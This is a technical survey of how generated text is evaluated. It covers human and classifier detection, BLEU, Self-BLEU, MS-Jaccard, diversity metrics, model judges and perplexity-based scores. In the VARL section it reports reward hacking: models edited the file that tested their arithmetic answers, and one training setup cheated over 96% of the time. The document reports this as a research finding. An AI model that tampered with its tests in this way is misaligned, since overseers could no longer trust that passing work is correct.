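After the task, readers listed grammatical errors, odd word choices, contradictions and a lack of emotion as signs of machine writing. They also listed vague and generic writing, even though the least varied generators fooled them most. A reader may need to see several generic reviews from one source before becoming suspicious.

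Agreement improved when Gârbacea and colleagues took the readers' majority vote as the correct label instead of the review's true origin. The classifiers' rankings then correlated positively with the readers', though still less strongly than BLEU's did. The researchers suggest that some of the supposedly real Amazon reviews may have been written by bots, which would have misled the classifiers. But they did not retrain the classifiers on human labels, and changing the test labels alone can produce much of this effect. For example, the LSTM classifier labelled nearly every review from the generator Contexts to Sequences as generated. When readers' votes are the standard, each of these labels counts as correct only if most readers agreed, so the classifier's accuracy on this generator becomes the readers' accuracy, even though the classifier's answers have not changed.

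### Length, rare words and decoding

Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, tested a discriminator on Smart Reply, Google's system for suggesting short answers to emails. An automatic evaluator was attractive because privacy rules kept people from reading the data. They left the reply generator unchanged and trained a recurrent network to distinguish its replies from human ones. The network was 62.5% accurate.

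The discriminator relied too heavily on length and favoured longer replies even when they were incoherent. Among replies of equal length, it preferred less common wording, such as "Ya" over "Yes", and it consistently left "Thank you" out of its top choices. These preferences reflect known weaknesses of the generator, which wrote too many short, stock replies, but they are a poor guide to choosing a reply, since "Thank you" is often the right answer. Kannan and Vinyals had no evidence that a model that fooled the discriminator more often would do better with people.

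They also noticed that discriminators have more difficulty recognising randomly sampled replies than replies chosen by beam search, although people usually prefer some search. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) tested this conflict in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*. They generated text from the language model GPT-2 with three decoding settings, which are rules for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. Untruncated sampling can choose any token. Top-k sampling, here with k = 40, chooses only from the 40 most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, here with p = 0.96, chooses only from the most probable tokens that together make up about 96% of the probability.

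For each setting they trained a separate classifier based on BERT, a pretrained language model, with up to 250,000 examples each of generated and real web text. University students judged the same kinds of excerpts. These are the results for passages of 192 tokens:

| Decoding setting | Classifier accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 88% | 64% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 81% | 77% |
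| Untruncated | 79% | 71% |

Top-k sampling removes the unlikely words that often lead to nonsense, so people have fewer errors to notice. It also makes common words too frequent, which a classifier can learn to recognise. The human study had only 50 generated excerpts per setting, so the difference between 77% and 71% means little. Ippolito and colleagues treat those two settings as equally hard for people.

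The excess of common words is still a useful explanation for later models. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often a decoding rule would have excluded the next word of a human text. Averaged over five open models, top-k sampling excluded 18% of human-chosen tokens at k = 10 and 8% at k = 50. The excluded tokens were disproportionately content words. Simple classifiers using only a text's predictability and the variety of its word sequences could separate human from generated text very well. A generator can therefore be easy to detect because of words it never uses, even though a reader is unlikely to notice their absence in a single passage.

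### How reliable human readers are

Ippolito and colleagues first tested untrained online workers, whose accuracy was about 50% even on the longest passages. Of the answers these workers marked as "definitely" human or generated, more than 70% were "human", although half the passages were generated. A study of these workers alone would have concluded that people could not distinguish GPT-2's output from human writing. The researchers then tested the students, who had first worked through ten examples together. The students averaged 71%, and the best of them reached 85% or more.

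Even so, two randomly chosen raters agreed on only 59% of excerpts, while raters and classifiers agreed on 61% to 70%, depending on the classifier. When readers agree with each other this little, a low correlation between a metric and one reader is as much evidence about the reader as about the metric. Averaging several readers' votes helps, but it does not remove a bias they share, such as a tendency to answer "human".

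Experience with language models makes a much larger difference. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to judge whether non-fiction articles were written by humans or by language models. Half were generated. Four people who rarely or never used such models for writing recognised 57% of the generated articles, but also labelled about half of the human ones as generated. Five frequent users, who got no training or feedback, recognised 93% and mislabelled only about 4% of the human articles. Their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

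This fits the explanation from the review study. Frequent users have read many texts from the same few generators, so they can recognise habits that would not stand out in a single text. The experienced readers pointed to overused words such as "crucial" and to formulaic endings, while inexperienced readers suspected any unusual word or neutral tone.

Such knowledge does not always carry over to a new generator. One of the five readers recognised 87% of the articles by GPT-4o but only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro, apparently because this reader took informality as a sign of human writing. Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in classifiers. One trained on top-k samples had an accuracy of 44% on untruncated samples, which is below chance. A generator can therefore seem to improve, whether judged by readers or classifiers, simply because its habits are unfamiliar.

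### Recognising a text and preferring it

People can recognise machine writing and still like it. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 annotators identified the source of texts in nine languages with 87.6% average accuracy, but they did not always prefer the human version, particularly when they could not clearly tell which version was human.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared detection with preference more closely. Professionally trained writers and three language models wrote short passages in the style of well-known authors. Then 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers chose between a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which. In one condition the models received instructions and examples, and in the other the researchers fine-tuned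 ChatGPT on an author's complete works.

The table gives the odds of choosing the AI passage for its writing quality, relative to the odds of choosing the human one. Values above 1 favour AI.

| | Instructions and examples | Fine-tuned on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers | 1.82 | 5.42 |
| AI passages caught by the detector Pangram | 97% | 3% |

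Fine-tuning made the AI passages much harder to detect and more appealing to both groups of readers. But general readers already preferred the AI passages before fine-tuning, when the detector caught nearly all of them, so a high detection rate did not mean that they disliked the writing.

In the first condition, a higher detection score strongly predicted that trained readers would reject a passage. But the detector caught nearly every AI passage and never flagged a human one, so its score nearly identified whether a human or an AI had written the text. The correlation is therefore limited evidence, since it may largely reflect trained readers' preference for human writing. It was much weaker after fine-tuning.

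Trained readers also agreed with one another about quality more than general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08 in the first condition. One general reader's choice therefore barely helps predict another's, although thousands of choices together can still reveal an average preference. A metric that tracks "human judgement" may track the judgements of only one of these groups.

A detector is of even less use for ranking strong models. *SlopBench* (2026) submitted 18 texts from six models to Pangram, which labelled all of them 100% AI-generated with high confidence. The sample is small, but it shows the saturation described earlier, since the detector was right every time and provided no ranking. In *LLMTrace* (2025), detectors were slightly better at recognising text from models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models' answers.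 This is the opposite of what we would expect if lower detectability meant higher quality.

### Model judges

Researchers who train language models adversarially now mostly measure progress with a model judge, a language model that rates texts or chooses between them. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives the prompt, two answers labelled A and B, and instructions on what to value. It writes an explanation and then a letter. The win rate over $n$ prompts is

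$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the judge prefers } y_i \text{ to } h_i\big],$$

where $y_i$ is the model's answer, $h_i$ is the reference answer, and the bracket counts 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. A value of 50% means parity. The alternative is a numerical score, such as GPT-4o's ratings in generative adversarial distillation.

Unlike a discriminator, a model judge is not trained on output from the generator it evaluates. It evaluates one text or pair at a time, as the readers of product reviews did, so it cannot detect that a generator repeats itself across prompts. A generator can therefore have a high win rate despite low diversity.

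However, the strongest current models can recognise machine writing from a single text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked 72 models who had written each text. GPT-4o was right 55% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. On a larger collection, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and flagged one of 9,687 human-written texts. These models have presumably learned the patterns in other language models' writing from their training data, much as frequent users learn them by reading.

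This does not hold for every model. In *Represented but misread* (2026), several models sorted human and AI texts the wrong way round when asked directly, although their internal representations contained enough information to distinguish the two. Neither result shows how authorship affects a judge's opinion of quality. A judge that recognises AI writing may mark it down, or may prefer it because it resembles the judge's own style.

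That second possibility, often called same-family bias, matters for adversarial distillation because GPT-4o scored students trained to imitate GPT-5-Chat, another OpenAI model. If GPT-4o gives higher scores to the style the two models share, a closer imitation would score higher even if its content were no better. Using several judges, as Ma and colleagues did, guards against one model's peculiarities but not against a bias that all the judges share. Desai and colleagues saw little effect of self-recognition when models judged authorship, but a model could still score its own writing higher when judging quality.

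### VARL, a worked case

*Right in the Right Way* is unusual in measuring judged quality, diversity and resemblance to human text separately. Its method, verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning (VARL), gives each output the reward

$$R(y) = c(y)\,D(\phi(y)),$$

where $c(y)$ is 1 if the output passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails, $\phi(y)$ is the part or description of the output that the discriminator sees, and $D$ is the estimated probability that a person wrote it.

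For story writing, the check is itself a model judge, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which compares each story with a human one from Reddit. The story passes if it wins. To test whether the generator had merely learned this judge's preferences, the researchers used a different judge, GPT-5.5, and different instructions for the final evaluation. On 200 test prompts, VARL increased the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. The 22% figure has a sampling error of about three percentage points, so the improvement is clear, but human stories still won most comparisons.

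To measure diversity and resemblance to human stories, the researchers also had GPT-5.5 label 200 stories from each method for 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing. For feature $j$, let $p_j(v)$ be the share of human stories with the value $v$ and $q_j(v)$ the share of generated ones. The two measures are averages over the features:

$$\text{entropy} = -\frac{1}{15}\sum_{j}\sum_v q_j(v)\log q_j(v), \qquad \text{distance} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p_j(v) - q_j(v)|.$$

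Entropy is high when the stories spread over many values. The distance is 0 when every feature is as common in the generated stories as in human ones. It is the total variation distance from the previous section, applied to one feature at a time, so it would miss unusual combinations of features. For example, a generator could produce the right shares of comedies and dark stories while making every comedy dark.

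A generator trained only on the judge's verdicts, without a discriminator, had a slightly higher win rate than VARL. It also had the lowest entropy and the greatest distance from human stories. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, so the distance for that feature alone is at least 0.4. About 30% of its stories were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods.

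The generator learned ominous, ornate writing from Gemini's verdicts, and GPT-5.5 gave it the highest win rate despite instructions not to reward verbose or "obviously literary" stories. This is the best evidence here of a style bias in model judges. Both judges may favor such prose, or the stories may have been better in other respects. Only a comparison with human readers could show which explanation is right.

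The training judge is also told not to prefer a story merely because it is shorter, and the evaluation judge is told that longer is not necessarily better. A judge may not follow these instructions, so comparing stories of equal length would be a stronger safeguard against length bias.

When VARL's discriminator read full stories instead of compressed descriptions, it relied heavily on their length, as the Smart Reply discriminator had. The length of the generated stories then fluctuated widely during training, and fewer of them beat the human stories. The descriptions made training more stable, but they cover tone, style and originality, which overlap with the 15 features used in the evaluation. VARL's closeness to human stories therefore partly measures how well it learned what it was rewarded for.

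The discriminator's accuracy during training would have been a poor measure of sample quality, because it depended partly on the rule for when to update the discriminator. The program updated the discriminator only while its accuracy on the latest outputs was below 80%, to keep it from becoming too strong for the generator.

Bug fixes can be checked without a judge by running the corrected program's tests. VARL increased the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65% and kept its edits about as small as people's. Training on the correctness check alone gave similar accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs. Training on the discriminator's reward alone led to small, human-looking edits but did not improve accuracy.

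*Right in the Right Way* explains that human examples directly show the size of an edit, but only implicitly show whether it is correct. If the discriminator had learned to recognise correct programs, its reward would have trained the generator to write them. An incorrect one-line fix can look like a correct one, so a generator can fool the discriminator while its programs still fail.

A discriminator's sensitivity to frequent habits can also be useful. In an arithmetic task, the model could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer, and about 10% of the example solutions did this too. Under VARL, cheating increased around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, probably because the discriminator had learned to associate cheating with generated output. Models that first imitated the examples and then trained on the flawed test alone cheated more than 96% of the time. VARL also raised true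 accuracy from 20% to 60%. Training on the discriminator's reward alone also discouraged cheating but hardly improved arithmetic.

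## Metrics that count shared word sequences

Human readers are slow and expensive, and capable model judges did not exist when researchers built the first text GANs, so they relied mostly on n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. They measured quality by counting how many of the generator's n-grams also occur in real text, and diversity by counting how many recur across the generator's own samples.

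### BLEU and Self-BLEU

BLEU comes from machine translation, where it compares a translation with one or more reference translations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula, which for a text $h$ and a set of references $R$ is

$$\mathrm{BLEU}(h,R) = \mathrm{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_n\Big), \qquad p_n = \frac{\sum_{g}\min\big(c_h(g),\,\max_{r\in R}c_r(g)\big)}{\sum_{g}c_h(g)}.$$

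Here $c_h(g)$ is the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs in $h$, so $p_n$ is the share of the text's n-grams that the references contain. The minimum prevents a text from scoring well by repeating a word, since "the the the the the" gets credit for only as many copies of "the" as a single reference contains. BP lowers the score of a text shorter than the reference closest to it in length. BLEU-5 counts sequences of one to five words.

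In translation, the references all express the meaning of one source sentence, so a good score is some evidence that the content is right. Text-GAN papers instead use every sentence in the test set as a reference and average the score over the samples, as *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2019) explains. A generated sentence can then get a perfect score even if each of its phrases matches a different test sentence.

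Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, a platform for comparing text GANs, turned BLEU into a measure of diversity by using a generator's other samples as the references:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathrm{BLEU}(s,\,S\setminus\{s\}).$$

A high value means that the samples share many phrases.

Suppose the real text consists of four sentences: "the dog slept all day", "rain fell on the town", "she read by the window" and "they left the town early". Three generators each write three sentences, and we count single words and pairs of words.

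| Generator | Samples | BLEU-2 | Self-BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeater | "the dog slept all day", three times | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stitcher | "left the dog slept all", "fell on the town early", "read by the dog slept" | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Inventor | "he sang in the garden", "snow fell on the roof", "they slept by the fire" | 0.33 | 0.00 |

For "snow fell on the roof", three of the five words and two of the four word pairs occur in the real text, so the score is $\sqrt{0.6\times0.5}=0.55$. "He sang in the garden" shares no word pair with the real text, so it scores 0.

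BLEU alone would give the repeater a perfect score, but Self-BLEU reveals the repetition. Neither metric shows that the stitcher writes nonsense. The inventor writes the best set of sentences but has the lowest BLEU. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) lists two flaws in BLEU, that it gives a repeated sentence a perfect score and that it penalizes new phrases, but still reports BLEU for consistency with other papers. Using only four reference sentences exaggerates the penalty for new phrases, but a large test set does not remove it.

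BLEU scores also depend on the reference corpus. Zhu and colleagues trained several generators on 10,000 image captions and tested them on another 10,000. Their maximum-likelihood model had a BLEU-5 of 0.392 against the training captions and 0.189 against the test captions. LeakGAN, a text GAN whose discriminator passes internal information to the generator, had the best BLEU-5 on the test captions, 0.230. But its Self-BLEU-5 was 0.780, compared with 0.408 for the maximum-likelihood model, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that it suffered from mode collapse.

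### Distinct-n and MS-Jaccard

Distinct-n, a simpler measure of diversity, is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-grams. The repeater's samples contain 12 word pairs but only 4 different ones, so its distinct-2 is 0.33. The stitcher's is 0.83 and the inventor's is 1.

The ratio falls as texts get longer, because common words and phrases keep coming back. Recent papers such as *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) therefore also report an expectation-adjusted version. With $U$ different n-grams among $C$ in total, it is

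$$\mathrm{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\big(1-(\frac{V-1}{V})^{C}\big)},$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary size raised to the power $n$. The denominator is the number of different n-grams we would expect from $C$ random draws if all $V$ were equally likely. For 10,000 words and a vocabulary of 50,000, it is about 9,060, so the adjustment raises the score by 10%. For word pairs, however, $V$ is 2.5 billion and the denominator is almost exactly 10,000. The adjustment then does practically nothing, although longer texts still repeat more word pairs.

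MS-Jaccard, which Montahaei and colleagues proposed, combines quality and diversity in one number. Let $C_n(g,S)$ be the average number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs per sentence in the set $S$. For real text $S_1$ and generated text $S_2$,

$$\mathrm{score}_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\{C_n(g,S_1),\,C_n(g,S_2)\}}{\sum_g \max\{C_n(g,S_1),\,C_n(g,S_2)\}},$$

and MS-Jaccard-N is the geometric mean of the scores for $n=1$ to $N$. Averaging per sentence makes it possible to compare sets of different sizes.

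MS-Jaccard compares how often each phrase appears in generated and real text, so overused and missing phrases both lower the score. BLEU only checks whether the generator's phrases occur in real text. The repeater writes "dog slept" in every sentence, but only one real sentence in four contains it, so the phrase adds 0.25 to the numerator and 1 to the denominator. "Rain fell", which the repeater never writes, adds nothing to the numerator and 0.25 to the denominator. The repeater's MS-Jaccard-2 is only 0.19, despite its perfect BLEU.

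The stitcher scores 0.52 and the inventor 0.17, so MS-Jaccard still ranks nonsense made of familiar phrases above good sentences made of new ones. Like an ideal discriminator's loss, it can also fail to distinguish the earlier generators A, which misses half of the real sentences, and B, which writes nonsense half of the time. Both would score 1/3 if all sentences had the same length and shared no words.

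MS-Jaccard corrected a misleading BLEU result on image captions. RankGAN, a text GAN whose discriminator ranks sentences, scored higher than the maximum-likelihood model on BLEU-5 (0.376 against 0.334) but lower on MS-Jaccard-5 (0.147 against 0.210). Real training captions scored 0.306 on MS-Jaccard-5, so even a perfect generator would score far below 1 on a test set of this size. Montahaei and colleagues found that MS-Jaccard almost always ranked their four generators in the same order as a comparison of quality and diversity over many softmax temperatures. This is useful evidence, but both methods count n-grams, so they could share the same errors.

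### Incoherent text with a good BLEU score

While developing ScratchGAN, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues showed how little a generator needs to know to do well on both BLEU and Self-BLEU. They trained a 5-gram model on news sentences. Such a model chooses each word according to what followed the previous four words in its training text, and relies on shorter contexts when those four words are too rare. On a scale from 0 to 100, it scored as follows:

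| Source | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model | 20.67 | 19.73 |
| Training data | 20.73 | 20.73 |

The 5-gram model scores nearly the same as real text on quality and slightly higher on diversity. One of its sentences ends with people who will "be best remembered as scheduled by accident and emergency units", which makes sense a few words at a time but not as a whole. A 5-gram model is a real version of the stitcher, and BLEU-5 only compares sequences of up to five words, the length the model was built to imitate.

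In *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly tested BLEU-4 by damaging real sentences in controlled ways. They used a collection of sentences labelled by topic and did three things:

- They removed whole topics, such as fiction, from the samples but kept them in the references. BLEU failed to register the loss.
- They deleted words at random. BLEU was not very sensitive to this either.
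- They swapped words within sentences. BLEU reacted more strongly here.

These results fit how BLEU works, since it counts word sequences shared with reference text. When some topics are removed, the remaining sentences are still real, so their phrases still match. Deleting an adjective often leaves an ordinary phrase, which can also match. Swapping words breaks up phrases, so fewer of them match.

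The same paper compared a language model with eight GANs. A GAN that combined a convolutional discriminator with an LSTM generator had a BLEU-4 score of 0.197, close to the language model's 0.204. But human raters gave its sentences 1.4 out of 5 for grammar and clarity, compared with 3.37 for the language model and 4.27 for real sentences. One of its samples contains "on his sit young woman woman woman". A version of LeakGAN beat the language model on BLEU, with 0.219, but human raters gave it only 2.47. BLEU had ranked the product-review generators much as readers did, so its agreement with human judgment on one set of generators does not guarantee agreement on another.

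Caccia and colleagues adjusted the softmax temperature of a maximum-likelihood model until its BLEU score was as close as possible to that of real news sentences. At this temperature, about 0.95, the samples still lacked overall coherence. In one, the Scottish government was "to make the changes as secret free environment based on competition". To get good samples consistently, they had to lower the temperature until BLEU-5 was twice that of real text.

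A generator that outscores real text on BLEU is probably using more stock phrases than people do. People often write phrases that occur nowhere else in a corpus, and BLEU counts each one as a mismatch. A model's text can have the same share of mismatches as a newspaper's, even though many of the model's are mistakes and most of the newspaper's are original wording.

### What Self-BLEU detects

Self-BLEU works best on extreme repetition. These are the scores that Caccia and colleagues list for news sentences, with the GAN figures taken from an earlier comparison:

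| Source | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Maximum-likelihood model, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| MaliGAN | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |

TextGAN's Self-BLEU of 0.96 means that almost everything it writes also appears in its other samples, which is clearly mode collapse. MaliGAN, a variant of SeqGAN with rescaled rewards, is almost exactly as diverse as real text by this measure, but its BLEU-5 is only about a third of real text's. A generator can therefore have a normal Self-BLEU even if its samples are bad, as long as they are varied.

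Self-BLEU can also miss a loss of diversity. When Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly removed topics from their samples, their version of Self-BLEU, which compares two sets of samples from the same source, did not detect the loss. Sentences about a single topic, or even expressing the same opinion, can be worded very differently. For example, "the film was dreadful", "I hated this movie" and "what an awful picture" share no words, so their Self-BLEU is 0. In *Random Network Distillation as a Diversity Metric*, Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) similarly object that distinct-n treats paraphrases as diversity. They argue that replacing words with synonyms should not count as an increase in diversity of meaning.

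The score also rises with the number of samples, because every added sentence is another reference to match. The first three real sentences in the small example share no word pairs, so their Self-BLEU-2 is 0. Adding "they left the town early", which shares "the town" with one of them, raises it to 0.16. Comparisons therefore need equal numbers of samples. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues used 10,000 on news. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* used 1,000, after a search of the Texygen paper failed to turn up the number used there. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes a common workaround for sets of different sizes, which is to score random subsets of equal size.

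The sensible target for Self-BLEU is the value for real text, not the lowest possible value. Real text repeats itself to some extent, and how much depends on the kind of text. In Caccia and colleagues' tables, real sentences have a Self-BLEU-5 of 0.24 for news and 0.42 for image captions, which often begin in similar ways. Their maximum-likelihood model scored 0.38 on captions, lower than the real ones, so its output may have been too varied, perhaps because of errors. The value for real text also depends on the setup. Montahaei and colleagues measured 0.329 for real captions from the same source, with different preprocessing and sample sizes. Each study therefore has to measure real text itself, using the same program and the same number of sentences as for the generators.

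### Measuring the diversity of language-model output

Researchers still use Self-BLEU, although text GANs have fallen out of use. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it "widely adopted" and uses it to measure how varied a model's stories are. To control for sample size, *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) draws 20 random sets of model outputs for each teaching unit, makes each set as large as the set of human texts, and averages the scores.

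However, the name Self-BLEU now refers to two different calculations. Texygen compares each sample with all the others at once, while *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* averages BLEU over pairs of texts. If a text shares a phrase with just one other text, the phrase counts fully in Texygen's version but in only one of many comparisons in the pairwise version. The stitcher's Self-BLEU-2 is 0.37 by the original method and 0.18 by the pairwise one.

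*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2025) compared the pairwise version with other measures of repetition on news summaries by six language models. Its main alternative is the compression ratio, which is the size of all the texts joined together divided by their size after compression with gzip. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more and has a higher ratio. Some papers, such as *SPA* (2026), invert the ratio, so a low value means more repetition. Computing the compression ratio on part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, can reveal repeated sentence patterns even when the words differ. Of the measures compared, this one showed the most differences between human and model summaries.

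The compression ratio correlated strongly or moderately with most other n-gram measures but only weakly with Self-BLEU. Shaib and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both, along with a count of long phrases that recur across texts. The weak correlation shows that Self-BLEU measures something different, which may not be useful. On these summaries, Self-BLEU ranged only from 0 to 0.047. After the researchers cut all summaries to the same length, every model scored either 0 or 0.001, a very small difference on which to base a ranking. The compression ratio was 2.96 for the most repetitive model and 2.19 for summaries written by people.

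Self-BLEU is also slow because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of texts. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) describes this as impractical for large collections. For a dataset of about 50,000 instructions, Shaib and colleagues estimated that Self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours.

Length distorts most of these measures. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compared full news articles, averaging 452 words, with the first three sentences of the same articles. The full articles scored 2.64 on the sum of distinct-1 to distinct-4 and the shortened versions scored 3.04, so the longer texts looked less diverse even though the writers were the same. Self-BLEU correlated only weakly with length in that study. *SPA* nevertheless cuts every text to 100 words before calculating any diversity score,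 which makes scores comparable but discards any repetition later in the text.

How a program divides the text can change the direction of a result. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) examines models trained repeatedly on their own output. With the text divided at line breaks, distinct-2, distinct-3 and Self-BLEU had each changed by less than 0.024 after nine rounds, and none had moved in the same direction in all five runs. With the text divided into blocks of 50 tokens, Self-BLEU fell in all five runs, which would normally mean more diversity.

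The models had changed a great deal. In the same texts, an entropy measure that depends only on the number of different tokens fell by 0.81 bits, while one that gives more weight to common tokens rose by 0.94 bits. The models were using fewer different tokens but using them more evenly. Both changes affect Distinct-n, so their effects on it can largely cancel out.

Embedding-based measures address the blindness to meaning. A neural network turns each text into a vector, and a common score is the average distance between all pairs of vectors. The result depends on what the network has learned to represent. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics:

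| Average distance between essays | Human | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of meaning | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Embeddings of style | 0.348 | 0.089 |

The essays were equally varied in meaning, but the language models' style was far more uniform. A study that used only embeddings of meaning would have found no difference.

Researchers have not agreed on which kind of measure to trust. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) notes that researchers have said little about whether n-gram counts, embeddings and model judges agree. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) holds that no single metric captures diversity and commits to a set of metrics in advance, which at least prevents researchers from picking the most favourable one afterwards.

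Human ratings may be less decisive for diversity than for quality. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes that people can only judge the diversity of small sets of texts, and that the quality of the texts can influence their judgment. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) may give an example of this influence. Three people rated sets of five stories from three training methods. They rated the method with the worst stories lower on diversity, relative to the others, than the automatic measure did. They may have noticed similarities that the automatic measure did not capture, or they may have been reluctant to call bad stories diverse.

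## Scoring samples with a language model

N-gram metrics compare text a few words at a time, while a language model gives each word a probability based on all the words before it. The model's score can therefore drop when a sentence stops making sense halfway through. Researchers have used language models to score generated samples, and have also tested the generator itself as a language model on real text.

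### SeqGAN's synthetic test

SeqGAN's win in its artificial test rests on such a score. Yu and colleagues called the random LSTM that stood in for real text the oracle, and had it write 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens. Each trained generator then wrote 100,000 sequences, which the oracle scored by

$$\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{oracle}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\sum_{t}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big],$$

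where $p$ is the oracle and $q$ the generator. (The published scores are evidently averages per token.) Yu and colleagues called this a "perfect evaluation metric". They reasoned that a human reader has learned an accurate model of natural text, and that a generator passes as human by writing what this model makes probable. In the test, the oracle takes the reader's place.

The trouble is that a perfect copy of the oracle does not get the best score. The score is the sum of two terms,

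$$\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{oracle}} = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the generator's output. A perfect copy brings the KL divergence to 0 but keeps all the entropy. Suppose the oracle writes one sentence 40% of the time and three others 20% of the time each. A perfect copy scores 1.33 per sentence, while a generator that only ever writes the most common sentence scores 0.92.

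Caccia and colleagues lowered the softmax temperature of a maximum-likelihood model almost to zero, so that it kept repeating a single sequence. Without any further training, its score fell from 9.40 to 4.58, which beats both the best published GAN score they list (6.91) and LeakGAN's (7.04).

To expose the repetition, they added the generator's own likelihood on held-out sequences from the oracle:

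$$\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{test}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log q(x)].$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are swapped. In the four-sentence example, the perfect copy again scores 1.33, but the repeating generator's score is infinite because it assigns three of the sentences zero probability. On the two measures together, the maximum-likelihood model outperformed SeqGAN, LeakGAN and Caccia and colleagues' own GAN at every level of diversity they compared. But a random network's output has no grammar or meaning, so even a fair win on this test is weak evidence about real language.

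### The language-model score and the reverse score

Real text has no oracle to score samples, so researchers train a language model as a substitute. Caccia and colleagues credit Cífka, Severyn and colleagues (2018) with two scores based on this approach. Tevet and colleagues trace the reverse score to Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2017).

For the language-model score, a researcher trains a model $r$ on real text and computes its perplexity on the $n$ tokens of the generator's samples. For the reverse score, the researcher trains a new model $s$ on the samples and computes its perplexity on $m$ tokens of held-out real text:

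$$\mathrm{LM} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{samples}}\log r(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big), \qquad \mathrm{Reverse} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{real text}}\log s(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big).$$

The notation $x_{<i}$ means all the tokens before $x_i$, and lower is better for both scores.

The language-model score responds only to quality, so a generator that repeats a few likely sentences scores very well. Repetition makes the reverse score much worse (higher), because a model trained on a few sentences gives most real text a low probability. Bad grammar also worsens the reverse score, since the new model learns the generator's mistakes. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* reports that damaging real sentences in each of the three ways described earlier worsened the reverse score.

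The same paper reports both scores for an ordinary language model and eight GANs, six of which were variants of SeqGAN and LeakGAN. These are five of the nine generators:

| Generator | Language-model score | Reverse score | Human rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 28.7 | 80.3 | 3.37 |
| SeqGAN, one reward per sentence | 27.1 | 94.6 | 3.49 |
| SeqGAN, a reward for every word | 37.5 | 80.7 | 3.27 |
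| SeqGAN with rollouts | 61.7 | 106.6 | 2.78 |
| Convolutional discriminator, LSTM generator | 221 | 2,273 | 1.40 |

The language-model score gives almost the same ranking of the nine generators as the human ratings, with only two neighbouring pairs reversed. This is good evidence that the score measures quality, at least among generators that differ this much.

The SeqGAN with one reward per sentence looks slightly better than the language model on quality and clearly worse on the reverse score. The paper interprets this as a gain in quality with a large loss of diversity. The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain. Over seven training runs, the human ratings of this SeqGAN had a standard deviation of 0.22, which is larger than its lead of 0.12 over the language model. The reverse scores differ by 14 points and had standard deviations below 2.

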